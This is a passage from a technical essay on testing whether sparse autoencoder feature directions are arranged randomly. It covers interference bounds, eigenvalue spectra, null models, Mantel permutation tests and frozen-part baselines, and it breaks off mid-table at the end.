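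### Random directions have a good average and a bad worst pair

The average squared cosine of random directions is $(m-1)/(m-n)$ times the Welch minimum. In our case, that is 16% above the minimum, which is the small gap between random placement and the best packing mentioned earlier. But the largest cosine between any two random directions is about 0.12, six times the Welch bound.

The average is often the more useful of the two. Suppose 41 features are active, each with strength 1, and we read an absent feature with a dot product. The reading is the sum of 41 random cosines, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{41}/48$, or 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, between one and two of the 16,343 absent features will wrongly appear to be present. With 10 active features, the standard deviation is 0.066 and such errors practically never happen. The worst pair hardly matters in either case,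 because it adds at most 0.12 to a reading.

This assumes that the active features' positions are unrelated to the absent feature's. If the 41 active features were the absent feature's 41 nearest neighbours, it would get a reading of about 2.6, well above the 1 it would get if it alone were active. When positions are random, this is too unlikely to matter. If features that fire together also lie close together, such false readings become a real problem, unless the network uses the overlap.

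A better linear readout than the dot product removes almost all of the 16% penalty. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) choose a separate readout vector for each feature, one that picks up as little as possible from the other features while reading its own at full strength. They then divide the average squared interference by Welch's minimum. For seven sets of random directions, with between 4.5 and 85 times as many directions as dimensions, the ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

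A low ratio is therefore not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement, although researchers have read it that way. Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 matrices from released models, 24 of them decoders of sparse autoencoders. All 40 had a higher ratio than a matrix of random directions of the same shape, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. On this measure, the learned directions are slightly less efficient than random ones. We would expect this if something besides low interference also influences where they point, but the measure can't identify what.

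### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

Accounts of superposition often point out that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, usually citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. By the lemma, any $N$ points, in a space of any dimension, can be mapped linearly into about $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions (times a constant) so that every squared distance changes by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If the points are the origin and $N$ perpendicular unit vectors in an $N$-dimensional space, the map nearly preserves the vectors' lengths and the distances between them, so the vectors stay nearly orthogonal. Therefore $n$ dimensions have room for a number of nearly orthogonal directions that grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 n$.

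The density of the cosine gives the same conclusion with explicit constants. The chance that a random pair has a cosine beyond $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among fewer than $e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$ random directions, the expected number of such pairs is less than one, so some set of that many directions has none. In 2,304 dimensions, this guarantees room for about 10 billion directions when $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and more than $10^{22}$ when $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

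With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however, it guarantees only about 300 directions, which is useless because the space already has 2,304 perfectly perpendicular ones. The guaranteed number grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 n$, which isn't large when the permitted overlap is small, even in thousands of dimensions.

For small overlaps the Welch bound shows that the limit is real and not just a weakness of the proof. Solving it for $m$ gives the largest number of directions that could possibly stay within a given overlap:

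$$m \;\le\; \frac{n(1-\varepsilon^2)}{1-n\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{when } n\varepsilon^2 < 1$$

In 2,304 dimensions, at most 2,993 directions can have all their pairwise cosines within 0.01 of zero, and at most about 29,000 can have them within 0.02. Overlaps below 0.02 made the argument for arbitrary placement in Mendel's essay easy to illustrate, but a model of this width couldn't hold 100 million features with overlaps that small. If it does hold that many, some overlaps must be larger, and sparsity must stop them adding up. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions already have larger overlaps, since a third of the pairs have a cosine above 0.02 in absolute value.

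### Random directions do not use every dimension equally

The covariance matrix is the usual tool for checking whether the directions favour some dimensions over others. Its eigenvectors are the axes along which the directions spread out the most and the least, and its eigenvalues measure the spread along each. The isotropic null favours no direction, so one might expect the eigenvalues to be nearly equal.

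They aren't, even with 16,384 directions. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes what happens when both the number of directions and the number of dimensions are large. If the average eigenvalue is 1 and $y = n/m$ is the number of dimensions per direction, the eigenvalues spread over the range from $(1-\sqrt{y})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{y})^2$, with density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x_+ - x)(x - x_-)}}{2\pi y x}$$

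where $x_-$ and $x_+$ are the two ends of the range. In our case $y$ is 2,304/16,384, which is 9/64, so $\sqrt{y}$ is 3/8. The eigenvalues run from $(5/8)^2 = 0.39$ to $(11/8)^2 = 1.89$. The directions therefore spread almost five times as much along one axis as along another, although the process that generated them treats every axis alike.

Random directions have unequal eigenvalues because of how eigenvectors are selected. If we choose an axis before drawing the directions, the spread along it will be within a couple of per cent of the average across all axes, because it is averaged over 16,384 independent draws. But an eigenvector is chosen after the directions are drawn, because the spread along it is unusually large or small, and with 2,304 dimensions to search, there is a lot of room to find such an axis. A new random set of directions would have much the same eigenvalues, but its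 eigenvectors would be unrelated to the first set's.

The spectrum gets flatter as the number of directions grows. In the same space, the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4 when there are as many directions as dimensions, but only from 0.91 to 1.10 when there are 1,048,576 directions. An eigenvalue plot should therefore look steeper for a narrow autoencoder than for a wide one, even if both sets of directions are random.

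This unevenness also accounts for the 16% penalty on the average squared cosine. The proof of the Welch bound needed all the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix to be equal, and they match the ones here up to a constant factor. The readout vectors in Borobia and colleagues' calculation compensate for the unequal spread, which is why their ratio for random directions is so close to 1.

### What should surprise us in a table of cosines

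Whether a cosine of 0.09 is surprising depends on how the pair of directions was found. The table below gives the cosines that the isotropic null exceeds only 5% of the time, for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions.

| How the pair was chosen | Cosine exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| Two latents named before looking | 0.034 |
| The closest pair among 100 latents named before looking | 0.089 |
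| The nearest neighbour of one named latent | 0.094 |
| The closest pair among all 16,384 | 0.128 |

If a researcher predicts that the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" lie close together and finds a cosine of 0.09, that is more than four standard deviations from zero and hard to attribute to chance. If she instead sorts the other 16,383 latents by their cosine with "Monday" and finds "Tuesday" at the top with 0.09, that is an ordinary value for the largest of so many random cosines. The evidence is then that the top latent is another day. Under the null, every other latent is equally likely to come first, so the probability that one of the other six days does is about one in 2,700. That calculation holds only if she decided which labels would count before she sorted the list, because most people could probably think of something that two or three of the ten nearest neighbours of a random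 direction have in common, even though their cosines would only range from about 0.08 to 0.07.

Random directions produce cosines near zero, so finding two concepts at nearly a right angle tells us very little. An absence of large cosines would tell us more. Among the 16,384 directions, we would expect 1.1 million pairs to have a cosine above 0.05 by chance, so if none did, something must have pushed the directions apart.

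A cosine of 0.3 is more than 14 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, although the two directions are still 73 degrees apart. Even a small number of such pairs is easy to detect. The 8,192 related pairs imagined earlier were invisible in a histogram of all the cosines, but if each had a cosine of 0.3, selecting the pairs with cosines above 0.15 would find all of them, with essentially no false positives.

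The average of the whole table is even more sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. Under the null, the mean of all 134 million cosines has a standard deviation of about 0.000002. A measured mean of 0.001 would be more than 500 standard deviations from zero, but it would indicate only that the directions tend slightly to point the same way, an effect too small to matter for most questions about individual features.

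A histogram that is simply too wide is harder to interpret. If the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.042, twice the predicted value, that would rule out the isotropic null for 2,304 dimensions. But random directions in 576 dimensions would have the same spread, so the directions might just use some dimensions much more than others, with no relationship between any particular pair.

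## Random with respect to what: the choice of null model

A wide histogram of cosines may reflect related directions or only uneven use of the dimensions. To tell which, we need a null model whose directions use the dimensions unevenly but are otherwise random. This covariance-matched null is one of a series of null models, each of which allows for something the previous one ruled out. The permutation null allows for any arrangement of directions that is unrelated to the latents' labels or firing patterns, and the co-occurrence-matched null allows position to depend on how often latents fire together. Later models in the series don't always keep more of the real data. The permutation null keeps the real directions, but the co-occurrence-matched null, which comes after it, generates new ones.

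| Null model | Held fixed | Randomised | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | The numbers of directions and dimensions | Every direction | The directions aren't independent, uniform draws from the sphere |
| Covariance-matched | Also how much the vectors spread along each axis | Everything else about the directions | There is structure beyond uneven spread |
| Permutation | Every direction, and every latent's label or firing pattern | Which direction belongs to which latent | Position is related to the label or the firing pattern |
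| Co-occurrence-matched | How often each latent fires, and how often each pair fires together | Everything else that could affect position | Position depends on something besides those frequencies |

### Why the isotropic null is so easy to reject

Vectors from a trained network rarely look like uniform draws from a sphere. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and they often share a large common component. A sparse autoencoder approximates these activations with weighted sums of its decoder directions, so the decoder directions are likely to inherit some of this unevenness.

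If every decoder direction has a component of 0.3 along one common direction and is otherwise random, the cosine similarity of every pair rises by 0.3², or 0.09. That is more than four standard deviations under the isotropic null in 2,304 dimensions, so any two latents would look closely related, even those for "cheese" and "Tuesday".

The effect can be extreme in language model activations. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) notes that average cosines between words approach 1 in the upper layers of some models. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, proposed correcting for this by estimating the average cosine from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations and subtracting it. Another option is to subtract the mean vector from the data first. But *IsoScore* (2021) shows that the average cosine then falls to about zero however unevenly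 the vectors are spread, so an average near zero isn't evidence of uniformity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity of any two tokens, and subtracting the mean doesn't necessarily remove the extra variance along them.

These results are about activations, not decoder directions. An autoencoder's constant offset can absorb the activations' shared mean, so the decoder directions may well reflect that mean less than they reflect the activations' uneven spread.

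### Effective dimension

To calculate how much uneven spread widens the histogram, suppose $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. If we choose axes along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the coordinates of each vector are independent, and their variances are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. Each term $x_i y_i$ in the dot product has mean zero and variance $\lambda_i^2$. The terms are independent, so the dot product has variance $\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$.

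The expected squared length of each vector is $\sum_i \lambda_i$, or $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. If many dimensions contribute, the actual squared length is nearly always close to this. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths therefore gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\cos) \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

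The effective dimension $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally used dimensions that would give the same variance of cosines. If all $n$ eigenvalues are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ and the variance is the isotropic value, $1/n$. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) applies the same idea to word embeddings, using the inverse of the variance of the cosines as an effective dimensionality.

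Li and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of the decoder directions fall roughly as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 in the middle layer they studied. They fitted that exponent to only the 100 largest eigenvalues. If we extrapolate the fit to all 2,304 dimensions, so that $\lambda_i = i^{-0.47}$, the eigenvalues add up to 112.9 and their squares to 10.43. The effective dimension is then 112.9²/10.43, or about 1,220, and the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with 0.021 for isotropic directions.

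This seemingly small change greatly increases the expected number of close pairs. Among 16,384 directions, the isotropic null predicts about 100 pairs with a cosine above 0.10. With the wider spread, we should expect tens of thousands, none of them meaningful. The effective dimension doesn't give the exact number, because a few large eigenvalues make extreme cosines more common than in an evenly used space of 1,220 dimensions. A researcher who cares about the closest pairs therefore has to simulate them.

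One dominant dimension can reduce the effective dimension more than a long, gradual decline in variance does. If a single dimension carried a tenth of the total variance and the other 2,303 shared the rest equally, the effective dimension would be 97. The formula would then predict a spread of 0.10, but the true value is about 0.09 because the lengths now vary enough to affect it.

For unit-length directions, the relationship between cosines and eigenvalues is exact. Let $S$ be the average of $d_j d_j^\top$ over all the decoder directions. Its trace is 1, and $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$ is the average squared entry of the Gram matrix, including each direction's cosine of 1 with itself. Those ones lower the effective dimension of a sample of 16,384 isotropic directions from 2,304 to about 2,020, so this gap of 284 is not evidence of structure.

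### Matching the covariance

The covariance-matched null uses random directions that reflect the uneven spread of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues initialized some of their autoencoders with such directions. They estimated the activation covariance from 100,000 tokens of web text, drew vectors from a zero-mean Gaussian with that covariance, and scaled each to length one. A Gaussian is a sensible choice because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so it adds as little further structure as possible.

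A null model can match the covariance of the activations or that of the decoder directions. A departure from the activation-matched null shows that the decoder directions aren't typical draws from the region where activations vary, but this might be only because they are more unevenly spread than the activations, as Li and colleagues found. The null matched to the directions has the same overall spread as they do, so a departure from it must reflect some other structure.

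This stricter version reproduces the width of the histogram almost by construction, because the average squared cosine depends only on $S$. A test against it therefore has to look at another property, such as the number of very close pairs or whether the directions form separate clumps.

Some statistics hardly depend on the covariance. Borobia and colleagues show that their interference ratio, which was higher for all 40 released matrices than for random ones, depends only on how unequal the directions' leverages are. The leverage of direction $i$ is $h_i = d_i^\top(\sum_j d_j d_j^\top)^{-1}d_i$, and it is high when few other directions point into the same part of the space. If we stretch the whole space, the inverse matrix cancels the stretch and every leverage stays the same. A covariance-matched null therefore gives nearly the same ratio as an isotropic one, and they differ only because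 we rescale the stretched vectors to length one. With the power-law eigenvalues above, the ratio would be about 1.001. The lowest ratio among the released matrices was 1.0055, so uneven spread of that kind doesn't explain the excess.

The cancellation suggests that, instead of stretching the random directions, a researcher can whiten the real ones (change coordinates so that they spread equally along every axis) and then use the isotropic null. But whitening also magnifies dimensions in which the data barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

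Matching the covariance isn't always enough, because a random direction should also resemble the real one in how it is constructed. Some experiments push an activation in a chosen direction and measure how much the model's output changes. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) notes that several of these used isotropic random directions for comparison. A later experiment matched the mean and covariance, but it pushed the original activation towards a random one, so every push partly removed the original activation. The comparison was unfair because other directions don't do this. The paper proposes instead using the difference between two random covariance-matched activations, neither of which is the original.

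### Shuffling which latent has which direction

The isotropic and covariance-matched nulls generate new directions. The permutation null keeps the real directions, with every clump, gap and empty dimension in their arrangement, and shuffles only which latent has which direction. No statistic computed from the angles alone can reject it, because shuffling leaves the set of angles unchanged, but it is the right null for testing whether labels are exchangeable.

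Suppose we want to know whether latents that fire together also have similar directions. We have a table of cosines, and we need a matching table of co-occurrences. Li and colleagues compared several measures of co-occurrence and found that the phi coefficient corresponded best to the geometry. To compute it, they divided documents into blocks of 256 tokens and counted in how many blocks both latents fired ($m_{11}$), neither did ($m_{00}$), or only one did ($m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$). Then

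$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

This is the ordinary correlation between two sequences of ones and zeros.

Nathan Mantel introduced a test for two such tables in 1967, to find out whether cases of cancer cluster in space and time. Applied to latents, it works as follows:

1. Compute the correlation between the cosines and the phi coefficients over all pairs of latents.
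2. Shuffle the latents in one table, moving each latent's row and column together.
3. Compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat the shuffle $R$ times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as large as the real one. If this happens $r$ times, the p-value is $(r+1)/(R+1)$.

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), which tests whether image models place written words by meaning, uses the same formula with 2,000 shuffles in one test. The smallest p-value this can give is about 0.0005, and a smaller p-value requires more shuffles.

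It is important to shuffle latents, not individual entries of the table. Suppose there are four latents, for Monday, Tuesday, cheese and wine. Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.5, as do cheese and wine, and the other four pairs are at right angles. Suppose also that the co-occurrences follow the same pattern, so the correlation between the tables is 1. If we shuffled the six entries freely, there would be 15 ways to place the two high values, and the p-value would be 1/15. But there are only three ways to divide four latents into two pairs, so shuffling latents gives a perfect match one time in three, and the correct p-value is 1/3. Free shuffling makes the p-value too small because it includes arrangements that no relabelling of the latents could produce, such as those in which Monday is close to both Tuesday and cheese.

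### Pairs that share a vector are not independent observations

With 16,384 latents, each one appears in 16,383 pairs, and anything unusual about it affects all of them. A latent whose direction has a large share of the common component will have high cosines in all its pairs, and firing on nearly everything affects all of a latent's phi coefficients. The number of independent observations can therefore be much closer to the number of latents than to the number of pairs.

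Suppose a quantity measured on pairs of latents is the sum of a contribution from each latent and noise specific to the pair. The pair values have variance 1, with 0.1 from each latent and 0.8 from the noise. For 1,000 latents there are 499,500 pairs, and the usual formula, which assumes the pairs are independent, gives the average a standard error of $1/\sqrt{499{,}500}$, or 0.0014. But the latents' contributions alone give the average a variance of $4 \times 0.1/1{,}000$, so the true standard error is 0.02. An average of 0.02 is therefore one standard error from zero, though the usual formula would put it at 14.

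Under the isotropic null, any two cosines are independent, even if their pairs share a direction. This independence depends on the directions being uniform, so we can't assume it for real feature directions.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 autoencoders and finds that pairs with higher decoder cosines tend to have more similar written explanations. The average of 700 pairs per autoencoder could involve as few as 38 latents or as many as 1,400, and a single vague explanation would affect every pair that includes it. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how certain the result is. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 autoencoders, which is more persuasive, although autoencoders trained on the same model aren't independent either.

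Mantel's procedure deals with shared latents correctly, but it can produce too many false positives when both quantities vary smoothly across space. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of independent quantities that each varied smoothly across a map. A test at the 5% level should have given false positives in 5% of the simulations. With 50 sites and the strongest smoothness they tried, the rate was 25 to 40%, and with 200 sites it was up to 55%. A common variant, the partial Mantel test, is meant to control for geographical distance. In a simulation based on the sites and elevations of a real study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon, it still gave 27.5% false positives.

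Shuffling destroys the smoothness along with any relationship between the quantities. Two smooth maps often resemble each other by accident, but a smooth map rarely resembles a scrambled one, so the shuffled data make accidental resemblance look rarer than it is. Guillot and Rousset conclude that the hypothesis the test rejects in such cases is that there is no spatial structure. The test is valid if the values are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally probable.

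Latents' directions and their co-occurrences can both vary with a third property, such as how often the latents fire. When Li and colleagues ranked the latents of one autoencoder by firing frequency, the last third of the ranking leaned more towards the directions in which the activations vary most. A Mantel test might therefore find a relationship between direction and co-occurrence that exists only because both are related to frequency. One remedy is to shuffle latents only with others that fire about equally often. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* similarly controls for word length by shuffling category labels only among words of similar length.

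### Keeping co-occurrence and randomising the rest

If we reject the permutation null because latents that fire together lie close together, positions could still be random given co-occurrence, which is the weakest version of the randomness hypothesis. To test that version, we need a null in which only co-occurrence can affect position.

It is better to generate actual directions than to sort the pairs of latents into groups with similar co-occurrence and shuffle the cosines within each group. The cosines among any three directions constrain one another. Shuffling entries separately ignores this, so it usually produces a table of cosines that no set of directions could have.

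Phi coefficients are correlations, so the whole table of them is a valid correlation matrix. For each of the 2,304 coordinates, we can draw one random number per latent from a Gaussian with those correlations, and then scale each latent's vector to length one. The resulting directions are random apart from the correlations. Two latents with a phi coefficient of 0.3 get a cosine of about 0.3, give or take 0.02. Real cosines may follow co-occurrence less closely than this, so we can weaken the correlations with a weight for each latent, estimated from its firing rate.

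If real directions depart from this null, something besides firing rates and pairwise co-occurrence influences where they point. The close pair of latents for base64 digits and letters may be an example, depending on how co-occurrence is measured. Base64 digits and letters rarely share a token but nearly always share a block of 256 tokens, so the pair might be an exception under a token-level null but not under a block-level one.

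A rejection could also reflect co-occurrence among three or more latents. Suppose latents A and B fire independently, each half the time, and C fires when exactly one of them does. Each pair is then independent, but any two determine the third. If their directions showed a pattern, the null would be rejected because of this three-way co-occurrence.

A researcher could instead randomise the firing patterns. Neuroscientists have a standard tool for this, the pairwise maximum-entropy model, which reproduces how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together and is otherwise as random as possible. For latents that are on ($\sigma_i = 1$) or off ($\sigma_i = 0$), it gives each pattern the probability

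$$P(\sigma) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i\sigma_i + \sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j\Big)$$

where fitting adjusts the $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$ until the frequencies match. An autoencoder of our size would need 134 million values of $J_{ij}$. Size isn't the only difficulty. Rostami, Porta Mana and colleagues (2017), in *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models*, show that for large populations the model can develop a second, unrealistic state in which as many as 90% of the neurons are active at once, and the usual fitting procedure then fails to find the right distribution. *A Tractable Method for Describing Complex Couplings between Neurons and Population Rate* offers a cheaper model that keeps each neuron's firing rate and its correlation with the total number of active neurons. It doesn't keep the individual pairs, so it is a weaker null.

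### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they began to report patterns in the joint activity of many neurons. In the motor cortex of monkeys, for example, the activity of the whole population seems to rotate in a plane while the animal reaches. But each neuron's activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated, and similar reaches produce similar activity. An analysis that searches for the plane with the clearest rotation might find rotation in any data with these properties.

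Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) asked whether such population structure is an expected by-product of simpler, known features. They treated a recording as a three-way table of neurons, times and experimental conditions. They generated artificial recordings, called surrogates, with the same covariances across neurons, across times and across conditions, but otherwise as random as possible. If the same analysis finds equally strong rotation in the surrogates, the rotation in the real data needs no explanation beyond these covariances.

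*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* later used the method with 1,000 surrogate recordings and found significantly more rotation in the real neural activity than in the surrogates. The study also examined muscle activity, for which there were far fewer signals. When the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match, the neural result was no longer significant. A failure to reject a strict null can therefore simply mean that there are too few data.

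Decoder directions don't have times or conditions, so these surrogates don't carry over directly. Like the surrogates, though, random sets of directions can keep the simple properties that a sceptic would name and go through the same search as the real data. Someone who looks through thousands of planes for a circle of latents should look through just as many in each random set.

### Can a null model be too strict?

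A strict enough null will itself contain the structure we are looking for. Suppose half the latents concern code and have a component of +0.3 along some axis, while the other half concern prose and have a component of −0.3. This division creates a large eigenvalue, which the null matched to the directions' covariance reproduces. The null's directions spread equally widely along that axis but form a single hump in the middle instead of two groups, so a researcher who compares the widths of the two histograms will find no difference. A null that holds the whole Gram matrix fixed leaves no geometry to test.

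The objection also applies when the null uses the covariance of the activations. If activations are sums of feature directions $d_j$ scaled by independent amounts $z_j$, their covariance is $\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(z_j)\, d_j d_j^\top$. The activations vary most along the directions of strong and variable features, so a null with this covariance already includes an effect of how the features are arranged. Elsayed and Cunningham acknowledged a similar difficulty in neuroscience, where some researchers regard population structure as primary and the correlations between neurons as its consequence.

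A pattern can be a by-product of the covariance and still be real. If the covariance-matched null reproduces a pattern, the covariance is sufficient to produce it, but the covariance may itself result from how the network arranges its features. Statistics from outside the network, such as how often two words appear in the same passage, are safer to hold fixed because they don't depend on any decoder direction. How often two latents fire together may well depend on decoder directions, because training adjusts the encoder and the decoder jointly.

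A researcher can also add constraints to the null model one at a time and see how much structure remains unexplained after each. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) took a similar approach, using artificial activations built from latents. These behaved more like real activations when they copied statistical and geometric properties of the real latents, but they still lacked the plateaus found around real activations, where small changes hardly affect the model's output. The copied properties are therefore not enough to explain how the model responds to real activations.

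For decoder directions, reporting the size of the effect under each null is more useful than reporting only whether a test rejects it. Suppose latents about law have an average cosine of 0.12 with one another. If the average is 0.02 under the covariance-matched null, 0.03 when we shuffle latents of similar frequency, and 0.10 when we preserve co-occurrence, then most of the effect is associated with legal terms appearing together, and only 0.02 remains to be explained.

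## What the autoencoder and an untrained network produce by themselves

The null models above randomise directions or labels after training. But the autoencoder's random initialisation, sparsity penalty and limited training data could each create or hide structure in the decoder directions. A pipeline null tests for this by rerunning the whole procedure with random values in place of one learned part, which can be the decoder, the encoder or the language model.

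### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial features most autoencoders failed to recover, also trained autoencoders on activations from real language models while keeping one part of each at or near its random starting values. They used three such baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction stays exactly where it started, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
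- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the decoder and the level at which the latent fires.

They tried both isotropic and covariance-matched starts. The covariance-matched start worked better for the frozen decoder and the isotropic one for the other two, so the main comparisons use those. The main autoencoders had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time, and were trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

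The table gives three of the scores for BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is. The probing test finds the one latent that best separates texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and reports its accuracy (guessing gives 0.5). The editing test swaps latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

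| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched start | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fourth score measures interpretability. A language model reads the texts that most activate a latent and describes the latent, then a second model uses the description to guess which of 100 other texts activate it. Half of them do, so random guessing would again score 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

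In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match full training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores come from different baselines. The probing score is from the frozen decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues don't say which baseline scored 0.87, though it is close to the soft-frozen decoder's 0.88. No single baseline did as well as full training on every measure.

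"Match" also slightly overstates the result. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the fully trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per variant, these tests could easily miss a moderate difference, so the probing and editing comparisons without a significant difference don't show that the scores are equal.

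Some of the scores may also be too insensitive to distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones. One autoencoder with a frozen decoder, trained on Llama 3 8B, explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. This supports the main conclusion of Korznikov and colleagues, that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found real features. It is weaker evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

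### Readable latents and random directions

A latent can be readable without a meaningful direction because the encoder determines when it fires. If a latent fires only on words about future deadlines, people will label it "deadlines", whatever vector it adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder learns to pick, from a huge set of random vectors, the few whose sum comes close to the activation, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. Having more latents also helps, because among tens of thousands, some will follow any given concept fairly well by chance.

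Sensible labels aren't evidence that the directions are right. If a decoder were initialized isotropically and then frozen, many of its features could have good labels, but the angles between them would be exactly what the isotropic null predicts.

However, the interpretability score of 0.88 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions may be far from random relative to one another. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start has a component of 0.6 at right angles to that start, and training determines where that component points. If it pointed the same way for every latent about law, any two of them would have a cosine of about 0.36, which is 17 standard deviations from zero for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Two latents that started at right angles could even reach a cosine of 0.96 if each moved towards the other's starting direction.

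Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has less than a $10^{-315}$ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents. The soft-frozen decoder therefore can't represent a given feature accurately. But any latent can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction, which is enough to produce strong clusters. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, leaning toward the same direction could add only about 0.10 to the cosine between two latents. The probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so neither depends much on the freedom to cluster. The comparison didn't include interpretability.

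### Directions left over from the start

Feature directions could also look random because training left them close to their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues followed one autoencoder through early training. After 5% of the steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, most had a cosine similarity near 0.8 with their starting directions. This resembles lazy training, in which a network reduces its loss through small adjustments to its random starting weights. They measured the directions only up to 10% of training, so their results don't show where the directions ended up.

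If each direction did keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point, 64% of its squared length would be left over from the random draw and 36% would depend on the data. Cosines between latents would then be about a third as large as those between their learned parts. Two latents with identical learned parts would have a cosine of 0.36, and two whose learned parts had a cosine of 0.5 would have one of 0.18. A histogram close to the isotropic null would therefore be weak evidence about how the network arranges its features. If the starting directions were covariance-matched, the leftover parts would also fit the stricter covariance-matched null.

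Rare latents are the most exposed to this. The gradient of the squared error with respect to a decoder vector is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_j}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = -2\,z_j\,(x-\hat{x})$$

which is zero whenever latent $j$ is silent. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 gets a useful push from only about 5,000 of 500 million training tokens. This may be why the autoencoders trained on artificial data with unequal frequencies recovered mainly the most frequent features.

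A researcher who saved the initial decoder directions can check for traces of initialization by subtracting from each trained direction its component along its initial direction, then testing what remains. Without the initial directions, she can compare latents that activate often with those that activate rarely. If the frequent ones cluster and the rare ones look random, incomplete training may explain the difference.

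### A geometric test with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder would make a good null for the common claim that latents that fire together lie close together, though they didn't test whether the arrangement of decoder directions departs from chance.

The usual shuffles pair real firing patterns with unrelated directions. In a frozen decoder the directions are also random, but the encoder has adapted to them. If two random directions have a cosine of 0.1, then when one helps to reconstruct an activation, the other is slightly more likely than average to help too, so the two latents may fire together more often than chance predicts. Or the encoder may use them as substitutes and fire only one at a time. In both cases, position and co-occurrence can become related even though the directions were never trained. One could test for this by computing the correlation between cosines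 and phi coefficients in both the frozen-decoder and the fully trained autoencoder. Any excess in the fully trained one would be associated with learning the directions.

We could run the opposite test with the frozen encoder. Random projections of the activations determine which of its latents fire together, so we could see how much arrangement the decoder learns from those firing patterns alone.

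The artificial data would give the cleanest test, because the true features were independent and their directions were random. If the learned directions formed clusters, the clusters could only have come from the autoencoder. This test would also need a suitable baseline, because the nearest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions already has a cosine of about 0.34 with any given feature. A low average similarity to the true features can therefore be no better than that of an untrained autoencoder.

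### Untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the autoencoder alone and randomised the language model. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Besides the trained models, they used four variants:

| Variant | What it keeps |
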